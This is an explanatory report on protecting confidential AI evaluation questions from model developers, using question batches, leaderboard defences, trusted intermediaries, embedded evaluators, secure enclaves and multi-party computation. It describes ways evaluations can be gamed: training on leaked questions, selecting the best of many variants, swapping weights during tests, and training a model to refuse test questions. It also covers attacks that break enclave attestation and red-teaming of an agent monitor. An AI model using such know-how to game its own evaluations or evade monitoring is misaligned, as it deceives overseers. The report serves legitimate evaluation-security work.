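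That range may be too wide for a safety decision. If a government wants extra safeguards for any model that can answer more than half the questions, a score of 55% on 100 questions isn't enough evidence that a model qualifies, while 55% on 600 probably is. The evaluator could send 100 questions first and send more only if the score is too close to the threshold. It should decide in advance when to stop, because someone who keeps adding questions until the answer looks clear is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

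Testing several developers doesn't use up the question bank any faster, because a question sent only to OpenAI is still new to Anthropic. The evaluator can use the same six batches for each company, but it needs to record which questions each one has received. It can also use one batch to test all the settings of a new model, as long as it runs them before the developer has time to update the model.

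Comparing one release with the next is harder. When two models answer different batches, the errors combine to √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. The new model would have to score about 14 points higher for the evaluator to be fairly confident that it was better, because its batch might have been easier.

The evaluator can avoid this by sending the new batch to the old model as well. The comparison then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are about equally good and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/100) ≈ 4.5 points. The developer receives no extra questions, but the method works only while the developer still offers the old model.

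Another solution is a common anchor subset, a group of questions that appears in every test. Suppose each test has the same 40 anchor questions and 60 unused ones. The bank lasts nine releases instead of six, because each release uses up only 60 of the other 560 questions. With the same rate of disagreement, the anchors reduce the standard error of the comparison from about 7 points to 5.6, if the evaluator gives more weight to the more precise part. The anchors also help explain a low score. If a new model matches the old one on the anchors but does much worse on the unused questions, those questions are probably harder.

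The anchors are also most at risk because the developer receives them with every release. If the developer trains on them, its next model will do better on the anchors than on the unused questions. The evaluator may then decide that the unused questions were too hard and raise the model's score to compensate. The 40 leaked questions would then inflate the result for all 100.

Taking each test's anchors from the questions that were new in the previous test would be safer. Consecutive tests would still share 40 questions and the bank would still last nine releases, but the developer would receive each question in at most two tests. Comparisons over several years would be less precise, because each link between tests adds some error.

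Before sending any questions, the evaluator can also run open-weight models on all 600 on its own computers, then sort the questions into batches that are about equally difficult. MLCommons is adopting item response theory, a method that exam boards use for similar purposes. In one common version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With good estimates of a and b, an evaluator can compare models that answered different questions. But those estimates require answers from earlier models, so they aren't available for reserve questions that no model has processed.

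### How repeated scores leak information

A developer can learn about a test from its scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants have the questions but not the answers and can submit many attempts.

An entrant who knows nothing about a subject could submit 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 100 yes/no questions. By chance, about 92 of the sheets will score above 50, and those will average about 54. Because each of these sheets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than not, a majority vote among them on every question will get about 80 right. On new questions, the entrant would still score about 50.

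With k submissions and n questions, this attack can raise the score by an amount that grows roughly as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt tried it on 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack greatly improved the public score but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

A defence called the Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again and can't tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. For k attempts on a test set of n examples, the largest error in the leaderboard is then of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of attempts. A practical version sets the margin from the random variation between two attempts. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest run by the competition company Kaggle, it produced nearly the same ranking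 as Kaggle's own system.

The Ladder is weaker if one entrant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given leaderboard accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI evaluator should therefore treat all of a developer's teams and unreleased models as one entrant.

A developer can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and picking the best, as one company did with 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. If all 27 had a true ability of 50% and their mistakes were independent, the best would score about 60% on a 100-question test and 54% on a 600-question test. Similar versions tend to miss the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. Sending fewer questions still makes the problem worse, so an evaluator who uses small batches has more reason to limit attempts.

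ARC Prize Foundation tells developers that its evaluations are not "an iterative development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated feedback for improving their models. But its competition allows repeated attempts, and entrants made 15,154 in 2025. Entrants saw their scores on the semi-private puzzles during the contest, but the foundation chose the winners by their scores on the private ones. An entrant who had merely tuned a program to the visible scores would have gained little.

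The Ladder is less suitable for dangerous-capability tests because it hides any drop in the score, and a sudden drop may be the best sign that a developer has trained its model to refuse the test questions. The evaluator should therefore keep every score but tell the developer only what it needs to know, perhaps just whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. The evaluator should be most careful with marks for individual questions, because a single marked answer sheet from a yes/no test gives the developer the entire answer key.

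## Running the test offline or through a trusted third party

An evaluator that keeps its questions off the developer's servers can reuse them as often as it likes. Without special hardware, this requires the evaluator, or a third party both sides trust, to run the model. That is simple when the weights are public, but the developer of a closed model would have to give its weights to whoever runs the test.

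| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator, and its cloud company if it rents servers | Anyone |
| Competition without internet access | The organiser and the company that runs the machines | The same two, and the public once contestants publish |
| Closed weights on an isolated machine | The evaluator and the machine's operator | The developer and the machine's operator |
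| Neutral intermediary | The evaluator and the intermediary | The developer and the intermediary |
| Evaluators embedded in the developer | The evaluator and the developer | The developer |

### Open weights on the evaluator's machines

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, runs Chinese open-weight models itself. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent nothing to the APIs of Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies that host their models. Neither developer therefore received CAISI's private questions through these tests. Those questions include 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and a set of sensitive biology questions.

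The developer of an open-weight model doesn't need to trust anyone with the weights, because they are already public. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists private hosting, "with no data returning to the model providers", among the benefits of open weights. But an evaluator who rents cloud servers still has to trust the cloud company, which controls the machines that process the questions. CAISI does not name its cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out cloud servers and also develop models, so an evaluator with very hazardous questions may prefer to buy its own servers.

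CAISI's unpublished tests gave a less flattering picture of DeepSeek V4 Pro than DeepSeek's own results, which put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap with Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider on the unpublished tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
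| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | 63% |

PortBench is CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The pattern could be explained by DeepSeek having trained on the public tests, or by its model being weaker at the skills that the unpublished tests measure. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

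CAISI kept PortBench away from the Chinese developers. To compare GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, however, it queried those models through cloud-based API services, so the tasks reached servers belonging to the American developers or their cloud partners. Although the hidden checks that score each program can stay on CAISI's own machines, a developer that stored the tasks could still use them to improve its next model. Z.ai and DeepSeek couldn't gain an advantage in the same way, so the American lead would look larger than it is. There is no sign that this has happened.

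Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 graphics processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an evaluator would need at least 20 just to load the model.

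The evaluator also has to set the model up properly. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that uses 8 bits per number instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. Small setup choices can change a model's score. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

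A downloaded model lacks any filters that the developer runs in its own service. CAISI added none when it tested the Chinese models, and it warns that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially for safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, but Z.ai's service might have blocked the requests. The unfiltered version is still the right one to test for judging how much harm the model could do, because criminals can download it too.

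Evaluators who rely on this method have to wait for the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported running only a selection of their cybersecurity tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", which they did not explain. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one public benchmark of 41 tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's plan to test the model on the same basis as other open models "once its weights are publicly released". Waiting until then protects the test questions, but it is too late to advise against the release, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

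### Competitions without internet access

In ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle, contestants submit their programs for scoring and never see the private puzzles, whereas test owners usually send their questions to the developer. The scoring machines are offline, so ARC Prize's 2026 rules exclude systems built on GPT or Claude.

The rules would keep closed models out even if their developers were willing to submit the weights. Before contestants receive an official private score, they must release their own code and methods for anyone to use. Anything they take from others must have a licence that allows public sharing. OpenAI could hardly enter GPT-6 Astra without releasing it to the public. The largest open models are also impractical. Kimi K3, for example, is far too big for the four graphics processors ARC Prize has allowed each program.

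Contestants don't have to trust the organisers with much, because they must publish their work anyway. ARC Prize has to trust Kaggle, whose machines use the puzzles to score the programs. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose models ARC Prize also tests. Cutting the internet connection stops the contestants' programs from sending the puzzles out, but it doesn't protect the puzzles from the company that runs the machines. Nothing suggests that Google has read the puzzles this way.

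The contest also tests different systems from those tested through an API. Its winners are programs that fit on modest hardware and often specialise in ARC's puzzles, so their scores are a poor guide to the commercial models most people use.

### Closed weights on an isolated machine

A developer could install a closed model on a government computer with no outside connection. The government's evaluators could then test it without the developer receiving the questions. This would especially suit the 150 virology questions, because the hazardous text would stay on a machine that the government already guards.

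Medical AI offers a precedent. Trask and colleagues describe MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that lets institutions test medical models on private data without the data leaving the institution. Sending the model to the data is much easier when the model is small and a thief would gain little from copying it. The most capable general models are large, and their developers would lose a lot if someone copied them.

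Closed models have nevertheless been installed on government computers. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that they would run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Their stated purpose was scientific and national security research, not keeping a test secret from OpenAI.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These could allow something closer to a private test, because they "support testing in classified environments", according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting. But the public descriptions don't specify whether a classified environment would contain the model itself or just a secure connection to the developer's servers. With only a connection, the developer could still receive the questions.

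This evidence fits Trask and colleagues' statement that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. CAISI's copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are not exceptions, because anyone could download those models, and Los Alamos took OpenAI's model for a purpose other than protecting a test. But Trask and colleagues also write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for other work, such as examining a model's internal calculations. Such access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, including its employees.

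The most likely exception would be a classified test, which outsiders might never hear about. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations, so another agency might run a classified test, and CAISI's public reports might not mention it.

Under this arrangement, the developer has to trust the government to keep the weights secure, and a thief needs only one copy. The developer's software could also write the test questions to a disk that a technician later takes away. The government can reduce this second risk by keeping or destroying every disk and supervising any engineer who services the machine.

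An isolated copy also goes out of date. The developer has to deliver new weights, and sometimes new software, for each version, and the government needs enough hardware to run them. Unless the developer also installs its safety filters and search tools, the evaluator tests the bare model, not the product customers use. That is enough to measure what the model knows, but not to find out whether the product would stop a user from getting dangerous help.

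A law could force developers to accept these risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement for outside evaluation might reverse the current imbalance of power and seriously compromise model security. An evaluator with a legal right to the weights would need security as good as the developer's, which a small nonprofit would struggle to afford.

### A neutral intermediary

Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary that can see the whole evaluation and gives each side only the information it needs. In the virology example, OpenAI would give the intermediary its model, and the institute would send its 150 questions. The intermediary would run the test and return the answers to the institute. It would also tell OpenAI whether the institute had stayed within the agreed limits, and tell the institute whether the tested model was the one OpenAI sells. This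 would keep the prompts hidden from OpenAI and the model's weights out of the institute's hands.

This needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. Both sides would also have to trust the same organisation. If that organisation worked for several developers and governments, it would hold many valuable models and hazardous test sets in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. It would also need costly hardware and engineers who could run each company's model. If the developers paid for these, evaluators might doubt the organisation's neutrality, as many people doubted FrontierMath's after learning who had funded it.

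Kaggle already does part of a trusted third party's job in ARC Prize's contest, where it receives both the puzzles and the programs. However, the contestants have agreed to publish their programs, so Kaggle does not have to keep a closed developer's weights secret. A secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts its memory to keep the machine's operator from reading it, could do some of the third party's work. CAISI has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research secure evaluations of this general kind.

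### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access to the developer's offices and internal systems. This arrangement is meant to fix a different weakness of outside testing: evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

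By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

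OpenAI's version is more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the project. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week project as "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

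NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme does not fulfil the promise. He hopes OpenAI will use it as a step towards fuller access.

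Access to a developer's internal systems can reveal problems that no set of test questions would. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities through work that a customer with an API key could not have done.

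Embedding evaluators with the developer does not by itself hide test questions. Transluce may run some of its own evaluations at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and computing power, so it could read any questions Transluce brings. An embedded test may expose more than an API test, because the evaluator might also put the reference answers, scoring program and notes on the developer's machines. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar objection to other proposals for deeper access that keep the model on the developer's servers.

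An agreement could forbid the developer's staff to open an embedded evaluator's files, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to obey it, as with a promise to delete API logs. Inside access would be more useful for checking whether the developer had kept earlier promises. An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's storage systems could look for copies of the virology questions kept past their deletion date, searching by the institute's account and the test date without entering any of the questions. This is not the announced purpose of any of the four OpenAI projects.

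## Running the test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave hides its memory from the machine's operator, so a developer can load its model and an evaluator can load its questions without either seeing the other's material. Both sides have to trust a chip maker and a good deal of software instead of a neutral intermediary. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had tested one of Google's closed models this way. Google kept several roles in the trial that a stricter test would give to someone else.

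### How an enclave works

A customer who rents an ordinary cloud server has to trust the cloud company not to read their data, and not to run a different program from the one they sent and return false results. An enclave guards against both risks.

The processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk, so a technician who removed the disk would get only scrambled data.

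To show which program is running, the processor produces an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the enclave's software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

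A genuine signature doesn't make the software safe. If the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the program. A program the evaluator hadn't inspected could copy the test questions to the developer's servers. An enclave for private testing therefore needs an operating system that doesn't support remote login, a keyboard or a screen. It also needs applications that can send little or nothing out.

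The evaluator relies on three mechanisms to find out what is running:

- Measurement: as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the testing program. The processor signs the whole chain of hashes.
- Reproducible builds: the software's makers publish its source code and build it so that the same code always gives an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild a layer and compare its hash with the one in the report. Without this, the evaluator would know only that the enclave runs some fixed program.
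- Verification: the evaluator sends the enclave a random number that has to appear in the signed report, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The evaluator then checks the certificates and compares every hash, and releases the questions only if all of them match.

The enclave also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys when it starts and includes the public key in its report. This ties the evaluator's encrypted connection to the enclave that produced the report, so another machine can't take the enclave's place and receive the questions.

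Large models run on graphics processors, which need a separate check. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI models, describes this check for Nvidia's H100. The H100 measures its own firmware and settings and produces a signed report. The enclave on the main processor must use this report to confirm that the H100 is configured as expected.

Only the chip makers can rebuild the lowest layers, because they keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to trust the chip maker anyway, since the whole scheme relies on its certificates. The same code also runs on every customer's chip, so a cloud company can't easily change it to attack one evaluator.

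### Seven steps of a double-blind test

An enclave by itself protects one customer from a cloud company, but a private test has to protect two customers from each other. Computer scientists illustrate this second problem with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each would check the attestation before sending a number.

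Trask and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that uses PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. If the virology institute tested an OpenAI model this way, the steps would be:

1. OpenAI prepares its model's weights and the code that runs them. The institute prepares its 150 questions and its scoring code, and the two agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps at a cloud company, and pays for it. This party can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
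3. Both request the signed report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if a standard interface is enough.
5. Both upload their real code and data. They may black out parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the blacked-out parts still hidden, and approves it.
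7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should have them.

The institute cannot read the whole program, as the millionaires could, because OpenAI would want to black out the code that shows how its model works. Trask and colleagues respond that even a secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret. A model's code mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, using public libraries such as PyTorch. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, which excludes any that could send data out of the enclave. The institute can hide its scoring method in the same way, with a list that also excludes operations that could reveal the model.

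The results could also carry secrets out of the enclave. Hidden code could try to smuggle the questions to OpenAI inside a result, so the institute should let OpenAI receive no more than a total score. OpenAI has a similar worry about its weights, but limiting the amount of output would protect them well. At 2,000 characters each, the 150 answers come to about 0.3 megabytes, while the weights of a model that fills one H100 take up 80,000 megabytes.

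Keeping the questions in an enclave also helps contain hazardous material. OpenAI could not keep a flagged virology question for longer than an ordinary one, because it would never have a readable copy of either.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried this with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test on one H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of UK AISI's confidential ones.

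The trial was meant to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. It protected no actual secrets, and participants could see the model's full architecture. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code.

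Those 28 minutes are probably a low estimate for a real test. The participants had little reason to argue over five public questions, and nobody had to protect a valuable model. They still asked for a simpler way to confirm that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon that browsers show for an encrypted connection.

### The 2026 trial with Gemini

For the next trial, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit, tested it on reserve prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

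Google Cloud provided the machine, which had one H100 GPU and an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's technology for turning a virtual machine into an enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the answers afterwards. Its staff graded the answers without using an outside AI model, so no second company received the prompts.

The trial showed that a developer would put closed weights into an enclave and that two evaluators would put in confidential questions. Earlier proposals lacked this evidence. Unlike the GPT-2 trial, this trial involved real secrets on both sides.

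Trask and colleagues report neither scores nor the number of prompts, so readers can't tell how safe the model was. They also can't compare its answers in the enclave with its answers through Google's API, a comparison that could have revealed mistakes in the setup. The technical report does not describe a check that the weights matched those Google sells, either. Google knew about the test and chose which weights to load, so an enclave alone does not prevent a swap like the one Volkswagen's software made during emissions tests.

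The report puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and not from the trial. The authors also had an interest in the result. Fifteen of the 30 work at Google and nine at OpenMined, and the lead author, Andrew Trask, works at both. Others are from AVERI and the Singapore institute, so the authors include the people whose questions were at risk.

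Both Google and OpenMined call the model "frontier class", which overstates how advanced it was. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* describes a preview version from June 2025, so the model was more than a year old when Google announced the trial, and Flash-Lite models are small and cheap by design. The choice made sense for a first attempt because Google would have lost less if the protection had failed.

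### What Google could still have done

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." OpenMined also says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it describes three gaps in the protection.

The most important gap was that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or check all of it against a list of permitted operations. That would have required Google to rewrite the software that runs Gemini to use only public operations, which the team decided was too much work for the project. The team told AVERI this in advance, and AVERI accepted it. Google's software communicated through a channel that connects programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network to answer a prompt. But AVERI couldn't confirm that the code it couldn't inspect did nothing else.

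AVERI also could not rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated Google's build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets a file with a different hash. An evaluator therefore has to trust that the published hash matches the published code.

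The remaining gap was in the attestation. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave, so AVERI depended on Google for evidence about Google's own machine. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and Nvidia ran the checking services, and neither supplied the model.

None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. An accidental leak was probably much less likely than in an ordinary API test, because no routine log or backup of the prompts should have existed outside the enclave. The trial also made deliberate cheating harder, though still possible. Google would have had to hide something in its code or tamper with its own cloud, and keep the staff involved quiet.

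Trask and colleagues say they will work on these gaps. An evaluator could close one of them immediately by choosing a cloud service and an attestation service that are both run by companies other than the developer. This would move some of the risk to the developer, whose weights would then sit on another company's hardware.

### Attacks on enclaves

Research published in 2025 shows that a person with physical access to the machine can defeat some enclaves without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that a cloud company couldn't recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, and that breaking the protection would take the help of both the cloud company and the chip maker.

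In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached a device called an interposer between a server's memory and its processor to watch the encrypted data moving between them. Researchers had previously put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and used simple soldering tools.

The attack works because server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An attacker can't read the data directly but can recognise when a value repeats. When an Intel processor signs an attestation, it looks up numbers in a table, and which numbers it looks up depends on the secret key. The team recorded the encrypted form of every entry in the table, watched which ones the processor fetched, and worked out the key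 from a single signature.

With that key, an attacker can sign a false attestation on any computer. For a private test, this is worse than reading one machine's memory, because a dishonest operator could extract a key from one server, run the test on an unprotected machine, and send the evaluator an attestation that looks valid. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer.

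A related attack, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses map to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. SecurityWeek reports that its discoverers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix it.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a mitigation for TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its technology does not promise to prevent such physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a real fix requires new hardware. An earlier Intel technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect far less memory.

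The makers' position is reasonable for most customers, who rent servers in guarded buildings and mainly fear hackers. *TEE Anchor* notes that such data centres protect well against physical attacks. Some enclave users have begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors.

These checks would not have helped AVERI much, because guards and locked doors keep strangers away from Google's servers, while AVERI needed protection from Google itself, which owns the building. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must make sure they trust their cloud company. For a private test, the evaluator should therefore avoid the developer's own data centres, or use a building where both sides can watch the machine.

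Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers described a way for a malicious cloud operator to infer data from an Intel enclave by observing shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this. The evaluator would also check for such programming when reviewing code.

AMD chips derive the keys that sign their attestations from a more basic secret. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract this secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, using only software. An evaluator should therefore check which generation of processor a test will use, and refuse one with a known flaw of this kind even if its report shows up-to-date software.

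### Comparing the costs of three methods

The alternative to trusting hardware is secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result without either revealing its data. In a simple version, each party splits every secret number into two random-looking parts, such as 7 into 52 and −45, then keeps one part and sends the other to the other party. Neither part alone reveals anything, but the parties can add and multiply using the parts and combine their results at the end to get the right answer. They must exchange messages to multiply, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

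In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) measured how much overhead this adds. They ran three language models and an image classifier in three ways: on an ordinary H100 with a trusted party holding both the model and the test, on an H100 in confidential mode, and on two machines using Microsoft's multi-party system, EzPC. Times are in milliseconds per sample, and the last column gives the data that the two EzPC machines would exchange over the full test set.

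| Model | Trusted party | Confidential GPU | EzPC | EzPC traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1,322 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 8.32 | 8.45 | 12,157 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B | 52.98 | 53.54 | 12,269 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 329 | 3,167 GB |

Confidential mode slowed Llama2-7B by 1% and Airavata by 2%. BERT-Base, a much smaller model, slowed by 18%, perhaps because a fixed delay makes up more of a short computation's running time. These results broadly support Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for larger models, although Rajore and colleagues timed only ten samples per model.

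For Llama2-7B, EzPC took about 230 times as long as a trusted party. The two machines exchanged 38.6 gigabytes per sample, so a test of 150 questions would require about 5,800 gigabytes. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is fair for a small model and short text. But their samples were 100 tokens long, and current models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Kimi K3 is also 400 times the size of the largest model they tested, which has 7 billion parameters.

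Multi-party computation also leaves some secrets exposed. EzPC requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic hides even from the METR staff who work inside the company. It also assumes that each side runs the agreed program faithfully, though stricter versions drop this assumption. The main advantage of multi-party computation is that nobody has to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, so an interposer on the memory would not help a cheating developer read the evaluator's questions. These measurements date from 2024, and Rajore and colleagues expected the amount of communication to fall.

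Enclaves can also be slow if they lack a graphics processor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that uses only ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an unprotected graphics processor. At that speed, 150 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than 11 hours.

The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7 in their summary, but that ratio is for ordinary processors without an enclave. They expect a version with confidential graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

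Compression also affected the score. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text each version could process at once. An evaluator who has to compress a model to fit it into an enclave may therefore underestimate the original's abilities, which would be a serious error in a dangerous-capability test.

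### Linking a score to the model and the test

The more useful part of *Attestable Audits* is a public record of what the enclave tested. The enclave signs a statement containing the score, along with hashes of the model, the scoring code and the questions, and publishes it in a permanent log. The hashes reveal none of the secret material. If the developer also serves its customers from an enclave, that enclave can check that it has loaded the same model before it accepts prompts. A user could then verify that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

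This would prevent a developer from sending evaluators a safer version than the one it sells. But the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves too, and keep the tested version unchanged until someone tested the next one. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that even then, a user could extract some information about the model through carefully chosen prompts.

Enclaves can also help outsiders judge a secret test. Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor inspect only a random sample of the questions. If fewer than 95% of the questions in a large set are good, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If all 100 pass, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of a 12,000-question set is good. For the virology institute's 150 questions, the auditor would have to read two thirds of the test to do the same check.

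A dishonest evaluator could show the auditor good questions and then run the test with bad ones. To prevent this, the evaluator first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which fixes the question without revealing it. The evaluator then reveals only the questions that the auditor picks. The enclave later checks that the questions it receives match the commitments. Without an enclave, the evaluator would need a much more complicated mathematical proof to show that they match.

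### Models that need many machines

The 2026 trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would need 35 H100s just to hold its weights. Developers don't publish the sizes of the largest closed models, but Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Enclaves therefore have to work across many machines to protect tests of the most capable models.

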